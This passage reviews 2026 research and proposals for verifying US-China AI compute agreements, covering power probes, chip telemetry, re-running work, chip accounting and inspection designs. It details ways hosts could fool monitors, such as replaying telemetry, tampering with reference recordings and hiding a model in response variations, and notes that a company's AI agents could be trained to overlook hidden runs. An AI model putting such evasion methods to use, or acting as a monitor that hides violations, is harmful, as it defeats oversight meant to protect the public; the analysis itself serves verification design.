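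They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A program that had learned from three of the disguises caught at least 99% of the recordings made with the fourth, except when the fourth mixed small training updates into ordinary inference. In that case it caught only 48–88%, but adding a check for a dip in power that training causes raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

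A chip's own instruments can provide similar evidence without a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Its program recognised training with 98.2% accuracy overall and 43–87% on the hardest disguises it had not seen before. The study covers far more hardware than the probe study, but its method relies on the host to report the readings honestly. A host that controls the software could replay old readings from other work while it trains a model, so the method needs hardware that the host can't tamper with.

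The program in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) learned the current drawn by the work the operator had declared and flagged everything else, instead of learning to recognise training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of training, including disguised training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

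The reference recording is the weak point because the operator controls the chip while the inspectors make the recording. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Inspectors could test the monitor by running obvious training, but it would still flag more than 99% of that, so the test would wrongly reassure them. A host that can influence the reference recording has much the same advantage as one that picks the 300 chips.

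Programs of this kind may also fail on recordings made by other people. Kimpson tested two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, using recordings from the same model of chip. One detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every recording of one permitted task, in which a model reads a user's prompt. Inspectors who used it would regularly accuse honest hosts. The other program flagged only 2.4% of those recordings but entirely missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect.

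Both probe studies used a single chip. Installing a probe on every chip in a large facility would be a huge job, so Kimpson and colleagues worked out what one meter could do for a whole site. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the facility's power use rises and falls with them. Using a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, training with that disguise needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

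The results are good, but the power data came from a simulation. The meter also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it.

### How much computing a power reading can hide

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much calculation took place, because the same amount of energy can power very different amounts of calculation. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation on an NVIDIA A100 chip (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). An operator can do the declared work using less energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

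Let $\beta$ be the most hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. Then

$$\beta = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + b,\;\; \gamma\,(1-h)\right].$$

Here $h$ is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation plausibly uses between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$ of energy, and a hidden one uses at least $r_{\text{hidden}}$. The slack from idle power and cooling is $b$, and $\gamma$ is how many times faster the hidden work can run in another number format. The expression before the comma is the energy limit, and the one after it is the limit on chip time.

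For declared work in a common 16-bit format, the measured costs were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, with $b$ about 0.26 and $\gamma$ equal to 2. The worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of the chip:

$$0.42 \times \frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} + 0.26 \approx 1.16 \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \times 0.58 = 1.16.$$

A power reading alone cannot rule out hidden work larger than everything the chip could have done in the declared format. This is an upper limit, and an operator may not be able to reach all the extremes it assumes at once. But the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41.

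The ceiling fell to 0.059 in the most restrictive case, in which inspectors could, for example, re-run the declared work under the chip's observed operating conditions. If the same fraction applied to a facility with 100,000 chips, the host could still hide the work of 5,900 chips, enough to complete the example training run in about five months.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could re-run a computation by giving the same inputs to the same model on a trusted computer and comparing the results. This is the most direct check on what a host says it computed, but the trusted computer needs the host's model and data, which may be worth billions. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, though they admit that this is "a tall order".

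Re-running a computation can also give a slightly different answer even with the same software, because chips round after each addition and the order of additions can vary. A host caught running altered software could therefore blame the difference on rounding.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that this excuse is usually avoidable. Inference gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software, number format, division of the model among chips and number of requests each chip processed at once were the same. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so inspectors might not need the same chips as the host. The program matched a full pass through a model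 with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat only parts of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer regularly saves copies of the model and records which data it used. Inspectors could then start from one copy, repeat the training that followed and check whether the result matches the next copy.

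The developer must commit to its records before it learns which part the inspectors will check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a design that does this for customers who pay a company to train the company's private model further on their data. The company records intermediate states and gives the customer their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the recorded states. The customer picks a part to check only after the work is finished.

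Cankaya and colleagues would apply the same idea to everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on each cable would compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the host kept the data. The inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and the host would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would re-run the work without showing it to the inspectors. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chips. If the host has misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

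This design has not yet been built, and Cankaya and colleagues call for a hardware demonstration. It also monitors only what leaves the building, so a host could train a forbidden model and keep it there. Or the host could smuggle the model out by hiding it in tiny variations in the answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a facility with 200,000 chips, all answering requests at full speed, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Bit-exact re-running could prevent much of this leakage, because the host could no longer pass the variations off as rounding errors.

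### Whether there are other facilities

A host with a perfect record at its declared sites may still have a secret one. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, because a secret data centre may be hard to find and advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would use production and sales records to work out how many chips a country should have:

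$$\text{unexplained} = \text{made or imported} - \text{exported} - \text{scrapped} - \text{found by inspectors}.$$

Suppose a country has made or imported a million chips, exported 50,000 and scrapped 40,000, and inspectors find 900,000. That leaves 10,000 unexplained. Careless record-keeping could easily produce an error of 1%, but 10,000 chips are also enough for the 90-day training run. To get the error well below 1%, inspectors would need to see the scrapped chips as well as the paperwork. They would also need records from manufacturers and dealers in other countries, and some estimate of how many chips smugglers had brought in.

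A hidden site with 10,000 chips might be hard to detect from its electricity use, because it would draw about 11 megawatts at the rate used above, and plenty of factories use that much. The host could also divide the chips between two sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

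A secret facility also needs people to build and run it. Inspectors could interview engineers about their work and compare their accounts. A protected channel could also let staff report a violation. If 200 people know about the site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%. With only 50 people, it is 39%. But their decisions are not independent, because the same security service may have vetted all 200 and may be watching their families. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call these methods relatively simple but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

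### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues, whose work is a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, arrange the methods in six layers:

1. Security features inside the chips, which could keep a trustworthy record of what each chip did.
2. Network taps, which intercept data moving between chips.
3. Sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running some of the declared work.
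4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Intelligence gathering by each state.

They argue that any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance on its own, so a state that distrusted one could rely on the others. But until researchers make substantial progress, they expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers, whereas the three that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

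The layers may also be less independent than they appear in the list. Both the network taps and the sensors need a trusted computer to analyse sensitive data or repeat the work. If the host refused to send its models there, or an attacker broke into it, both layers would be weakened. Interviews and whistleblowing would both fail in a country where people were afraid to talk.

Harack and colleagues are more definite about timing. They conclude that states could use existing hardware to verify some AI agreements, such as those to pool resources for a common project. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would need specialised monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Their assumptions about the difficulty are deliberately pessimistic,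 but the five-year figure is a forecast that depends on states paying for the work.

The tests and designs of 2026 have filled in some of the gaps:

| Method | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, with seals and cameras | Inspectors could start with existing technology |
| Chips that report their location | Proposed; probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Proposed; probably needs only minor changes to equipment |
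| Current probe | Tested on one chip at a time |
| Built-in chip readings | Tested on nine types of chip, with honest reporting assumed |
| One power meter for a whole facility | Tested on simulated data |
| Exact re-running of inference | Tested; full emulation of a small model |
| Hashing all traffic in and out | Designed; no hardware demonstration |

None of the tests in the table involved a working data centre whose owner was trying to cheat.

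Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think states could probably verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This is convincing for locations and chip counts. If chips can't reliably report where they are, inspectors can go and look. Physical access also lets inspectors install their own probes, so they don't have to trust the chips' own readings.

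Visiting in person works less well for checking what the chips are computing, because an inspector standing beside a rack learns almost nothing about the work inside it. To learn more, the inspector needs to see the code, watch the host run sample tasks for the reference recordings, or take data away for re-running. Scher and Thiergart suggest temporary access to code to make power measurements more useful. But a host willing to let a rival count its chips may still refuse to show its code, which could help the rival build the same model.

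## Could teams from rival states inspect computing facilities despite obstruction?

The United States and China are the most important rivals here because they lead AI development. In the autumn of 2026, their leaders agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. Nothing either government published about those talks gives either country's inspectors a right to enter the other's data centres.

### What the United States and China have agreed

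Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Donald Trump set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both measures appear in the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and in the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

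An incident channel carries declarations that nobody inspects. Each government decides what to report, and the other has to take its word. In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" is "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

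Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI risks and for human control of AI, but does not mention inspection.

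Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Inspectors at a data centre could do little to verify that humans remain in charge of military AI, because they could not see whether an officer elsewhere had to approve a strike.

Trump's position on AI regulation is unclear. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), but he also told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi would work together on moderate safety rules. He has been clearer about access, saying in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

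The United States and China both have some oversight of their own companies. Six American companies that signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. But the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Domestic auditors alone cannot reassure a foreign rival, but they could create records for its inspectors to check later.

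### Four designs

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes the most open arrangement. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, want American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies to enforce an agreed slowdown. The inspectors would work beside the staff, question them, and have read-only access to code, work logs, internal messages and data on chip use.

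Choussat and Khoja argue that companies already keep most of these records, because they log experiments and often record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could identify the jobs that use the most compute and find out what each job is for. They could then enforce rules that they couldn't enforce by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own.

The proposal leaves open whether a company would host a mixed team or only the rival's inspectors, which affects whom obstruction would hurt. Delays by Chinese inspectors in an American company mainly hurt China if the inspectors only report to Beijing, but they hurt the company if it needs the inspectors' signature.

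The draft agreement in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is stricter about computing. Its authors, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that AI much smarter than people at every mental task could cause human extinction. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, at first with only those two members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

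- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, the draft bans the run.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the coalition's authorities must approve and monitor it.
- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, the developer needs no approval.

The upper limit is low, at a quarter of the roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that the authors estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. The draft also bans groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of NVIDIA data-centre chip, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until researchers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside them.

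Daley considers an agreement that would give warning of large training runs without capping them. The United States and China would have to declare any run above an agreed size in advance, and could carry it out only if it was monitored. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical secretariat governed by both countries would compare a narrow set of these records with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

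Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an international organisation, open to many countries, that would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud use, and data volunteered by operators. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities and make extra visits when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Unusual computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another.

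### How each design copes with obstruction

| Obstruction | Choussat and Khoja | Scher and colleagues | Daley | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host delays entry | Inspectors are already inside | Continuous access to known chips | A rapid challenge process, with no time limit given | Remote monitoring continues; no time limit given |
| A team member delays approval | No voting rule | A council of two at first | No voting rule | Automatic triggers |
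| A party rejects inspectors | No rule | Interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence add evidence | No rule, but records still arrive | No rule, but monitoring data still arrive |
| A party withdraws | Export controls, sabotage and cyberattacks | Sanctions, then disruption | Penalties for breaches; none specified for leaving | Not addressed |

Resident inspectors, like those at the missile factory in Votkinsk, are the best protection against a host that delays entry. The host can still obstruct them once they are inside. For example, it can take two weeks to restore a password, or move a project to computers that the company's logs do not cover. Choussat and Khoja discuss what happens if a country refuses or revokes access, but not what inspectors should do about a missing log.

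The draft by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors continuous access at known sites. For hidden chips, it relies on several methods, including challenge inspections, where the host again controls entry. The secretariat Daley proposes would have to request managed access, and the host could draw out the negotiations. He wants the challenge process to be rapid but does not say how many hours or days it should take.

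The design by Andersson Sundén and colleagues has the advantage that monitoring from outside continues while inspectors wait, but operators supply some of the data voluntarily. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntarily submitting chips for monitoring would reassure nobody, since each side would assume that the other was hiding some. Voluntary data has the same problem. A rule that treated a gap in the data as an anomaly would help, because a host could not then avoid an inspection by switching off the feed.

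**A team member delays approval.** Automatic triggers are the strongest answer in any of the four designs, since nobody has to vote before the inspectors set out. Somebody still has to decide how unusual the data must be to trigger an inspection, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that for later work. A low threshold produces many false alarms. If the organisation checked 500 facilities once a day and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, it would have about five false alarms a day, or 1,800 a year. The IAEA, by comparison, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would leave about 180 false alarms a year, but would probably also let more cheating through. A government that wanted fewer inspections could therefore argue for a high threshold while the members were setting the rules, without ever having to block a particular visit.

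The draft agreement keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but on a council of two, either member can block any decision that needs both. The draft also requires approval for medium-sized training runs, so the rules for that approval matter a great deal.

The other two proposals may also contain clearance inspections, though less obviously. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors block the release of a model whose capabilities had increased too much, but they do not explain how American and Chinese inspectors would settle a disagreement. Daley's agreement allows a large run only if it is monitored. If starting the monitoring requires staff from both countries, either country could delay the run by not sending anyone.

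If a party rejects inspectors, Choussat and Khoja's design would suffer most, because it depends on people more than the others do. An agreement between only two countries also has no other nationalities to draw inspectors from, unless they agree on outsiders. A large international organisation has more to choose from, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not say how many proposed inspectors a host could reject. Under Daley's proposal, the records would still arrive, but someone would eventually have to inspect the chips.

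Scher and colleagues want several kinds of evidence that do not depend on access to the chips, such as interviews, whistleblowers, and intelligence that the United States and China gather on their own. These could keep some pressure on a host that rejected inspectors. Inspectors would still be needed to check how known chips were being used, which according to the draft probably requires physical access at first.

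**A party withdraws.** If a country revoked access, Choussat and Khoja think its rival could still slow its AI work with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers, or cyberattacks, such as corrupting the data for a training run. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and would allow countries to go further to disrupt dangerous projects.

Threats of sabotage could make inspection itself less acceptable. An inspector who has read a company's logs knows which training run to corrupt and how. So the more a host fears sabotage as punishment for leaving the agreement, the more reason it has to keep that information from inspectors. Export controls are a weak threat for a simpler reason, because the United States already uses them. It tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. A restriction already in force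 can't deter a country from leaving an agreement, though an offer to lift it might persuade one to join.

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that if the chips remain in place, a country that leaves the agreement can quickly resume large training runs. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could set a country back a decade or more, but they decided against it because they want people to keep using existing AI.

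Daley doubts that a country with a big lead would join. His agreement works only if both sides expect development to continue and neither thinks that a small lead will bring lasting dominance. If a lead is decisive, warning helps the country that is behind, and the leading country has no reason to take part.

### How much computing fits into a delay

The sums here are illustrations and do not come from any of the four proposals. Take a facility with 100,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed. In a day it performs

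$$10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

If the facility keeps running while inspectors wait, the host can do the following amounts of work within the time limits of earlier agreements:

| Time limit | Work done | Compared with the $10^{24}$ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours: transport to the site under the INF Treaty | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 1.3 times |
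| 108 hours: from landing to entry under the chemical convention | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 16 times |
| 9 days: from request to inspection under the test-ban treaty | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 31 times |
| 24 days: the procedure in the 2015 agreement with Iran | $8.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 83 times |

The facility reaches $10^{22}$ FLOP, the point at which a run needs approval, in about four minutes, and $10^{24}$ in just under seven hours. Even the INF Treaty's nine hours would therefore be too long to stop a banned run that began when the inspectors named the site. Visits alone could not enforce the draft's limits at a facility this large. The inspectors, or instruments they trust, would have to be there already.

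Smaller facilities leave only a little more time. About 3,200 of these chips could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in nine days, and about 1,200 could do it in 24 days. A group of 16, roughly the largest that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need almost five years. But the same 16 chips would pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in 18 days, so somebody with a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of unmonitored hardware could still carry out a run that requires approval.

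A higher limit would make delay less useful. If the ban began at $10^{26}$ FLOP, the 100,000 chips would take 29 days to reach it, so a 24-day delay would not be quite long enough. The draft sets its limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. The authors cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could match today's $10^{24}$ FLOP run with about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which the facility performs in 46 minutes. Partly for this reason, the draft restricts research into better training methods as well as training runs.

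Discovering a run after it has finished "provides information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. The other parties can still punish the host and perhaps stop the next run, but the host may already have copied the model to other computers.

### What waiting for permission costs

If every run must wait for joint clearance, the host loses money while its chips sit idle. The draft by Scher and colleagues puts the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, 100,000 H100s, which are about as fast as the chips in the example, would cost $3.1 billion. Spread over an assumed working life of four years, that comes to $2.1 million a day. Nine idle days would waste $19 million, and 24 would waste $51 million.

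These figures leave out the building, staff and lost sales, so an idle site would cost more. But a facility waiting for permission to train one model could usually use its chips for other work. For example, the draft would let it keep running existing models for paying customers.

A nine-day wait takes up only 0.6% of the chips' assumed working life, a loss that a rich company could easily bear. The delay could matter more, since it adds 10% to a 90-day training run. But the largest run the draft allows would take this facility less than seven hours, so the developer could spend 31 times as long waiting as training.

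A slow approval system could also receive far more applications than it could handle. If the facility used all its capacity for runs of $10^{23}$ FLOP, it would start about 35 runs a day. The joint teams at Istanbul carried out ten to eleven inspections a day at their peak. Ten approvals a day would keep less than a third of the chips in use. In practice, a facility might do much less training and spend most of its time answering customers' requests, but a country with several such sites would still submit many applications.

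Approval by default would protect developers from slow inspectors. A run below the $10^{24}$ limit could begin after, say, 24 hours unless an inspector had given a specific reason to stop it. The risk seems tolerable as long as monitoring continues, because inspectors could still stop a run that turned out to break the rules. Runs above the limit should not be approved by default, because a party could then do what the agreement exists to prevent whenever inspectors failed to act in time.

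### Would inspectors learn anything a rival could not steal?

Inspectors would learn a great deal, but Choussat and Khoja think the danger to commercial secrets is small because a determined rival could already steal them easily. Employees move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign government can bribe or coerce staff, break into networks, or hide spyware in hardware before the company receives it.

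Daley worries that inspections could reveal more than trade secrets. A rival could learn how quickly a country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities do military or intelligence work, some of it without reading any code. Even harmless-looking totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of failures might show how reliable a country's chips are. The rival could combine these figures with satellite pictures and job advertisements, then keep them until it had a better AI system to analyse them.

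He expects that fear to feed the cycle of refusal and doubt. Politicians who dislike the agreement can use this cycle to demand stricter checks. Better monitoring technology may not end it, because software that detects a banned run can also reveal other information.

Choussat and Khoja are right that AI companies leak, but inspection could still reveal much more. An inspector with read-only access to everything would get all the secrets at once and legally, while a thief gets only some of them, usually late, and may be caught. Their argument also does not cover military work in the same buildings. If it is wrong even for a few facilities, a government may insist on keeping those closed, and the other side will want to know what is in them.

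Trump claimed in September that the United States was at least a year ahead of China. If he is right, theft has not closed the gap so far. That could mean that American companies still have valuable secrets to protect, or that the lead depends mainly on chips, in which case showing an inspector the code would give away less than he fears. The argument over secrets depends partly on which explanation is correct, and neither proposal settles that.

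How much a stolen secret matters also depends on the agreement's purpose. Under a slowdown, a rival may not be able to use a stolen training method at full scale while the agreement lasts. Daley's agreement only provides warning and lets the race continue, so every secret keeps its value and he has more reason to worry about leaks. But a secret learned during a slowdown becomes valuable again if the agreement collapses, so whichever side has learned more has a stronger reason to leave. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan may expose sensitive information because they consider a race more dangerous.

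Daley's remedy is to design each monitoring channel so that it carries only the facts needed to judge compliance. The host could also check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. The remedy would not limit what spies learn elsewhere.

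Daley also wants agencies, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring systems before governments commit themselves to treaty positions. They would measure what each system misses, what information it leaks and how fast it gives warning. Scientists did similar work for two decades before the nuclear test-ban treaty. AI changes too quickly for such a long effort, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin separately in each country or outside government. The tests might at least stop opponents from presenting every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible.

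### Who would do the inspecting?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put typical pay for IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers who develop the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A chemical weapons inspector has few better-paid jobs to move to, but an AI company could offer a good AI inspector several times an inspector's salary. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service and already loses expertise as a result.

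Staffing one resident inspection post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time jobs once holidays are included. Ten posts at each of 20 large facilities would therefore need 1,000 inspectors, ten times as many as the OPCW has. At $500,000 each a year, they would cost $500 million annually, which is a lot for an inspectorate but only a sixth of the price of the chips in one of those facilities. Governments could afford this if they were willing to pay some international officials far more than usual.

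Finding qualified people could be harder than paying them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. If the figure is 10,000, recruiting 1,000 of them as inspectors would take a tenth of the total. Most inspectors would need less expertise, since a technician can check serial numbers and seals. But the few who could tell from code whether a run was legitimate would be hard to replace, and a host could seriously weaken inspections by rejecting them, as Iran rejected the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

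Choussat and Khoja suggest that AI systems could read the logs and pick out suspicious work for people to examine, which could save a great deal of labour. They would let inspectors use the company's own AI agents as well as trusted ones from outside. The company's agents would be a poor choice, because a host that wanted to hide a training run could train them to overlook it.

Training would also have to continue throughout an inspector's career. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change enough every six to 24 months to require new inspection procedures, whereas the chemical convention's inspection rules have changed little since 1997. An inspector who left after seven years would know the methods of several competing companies, any of which might offer them a job. Even a host with no violations to hide would therefore have reason to check the list of proposed inspectors carefully.
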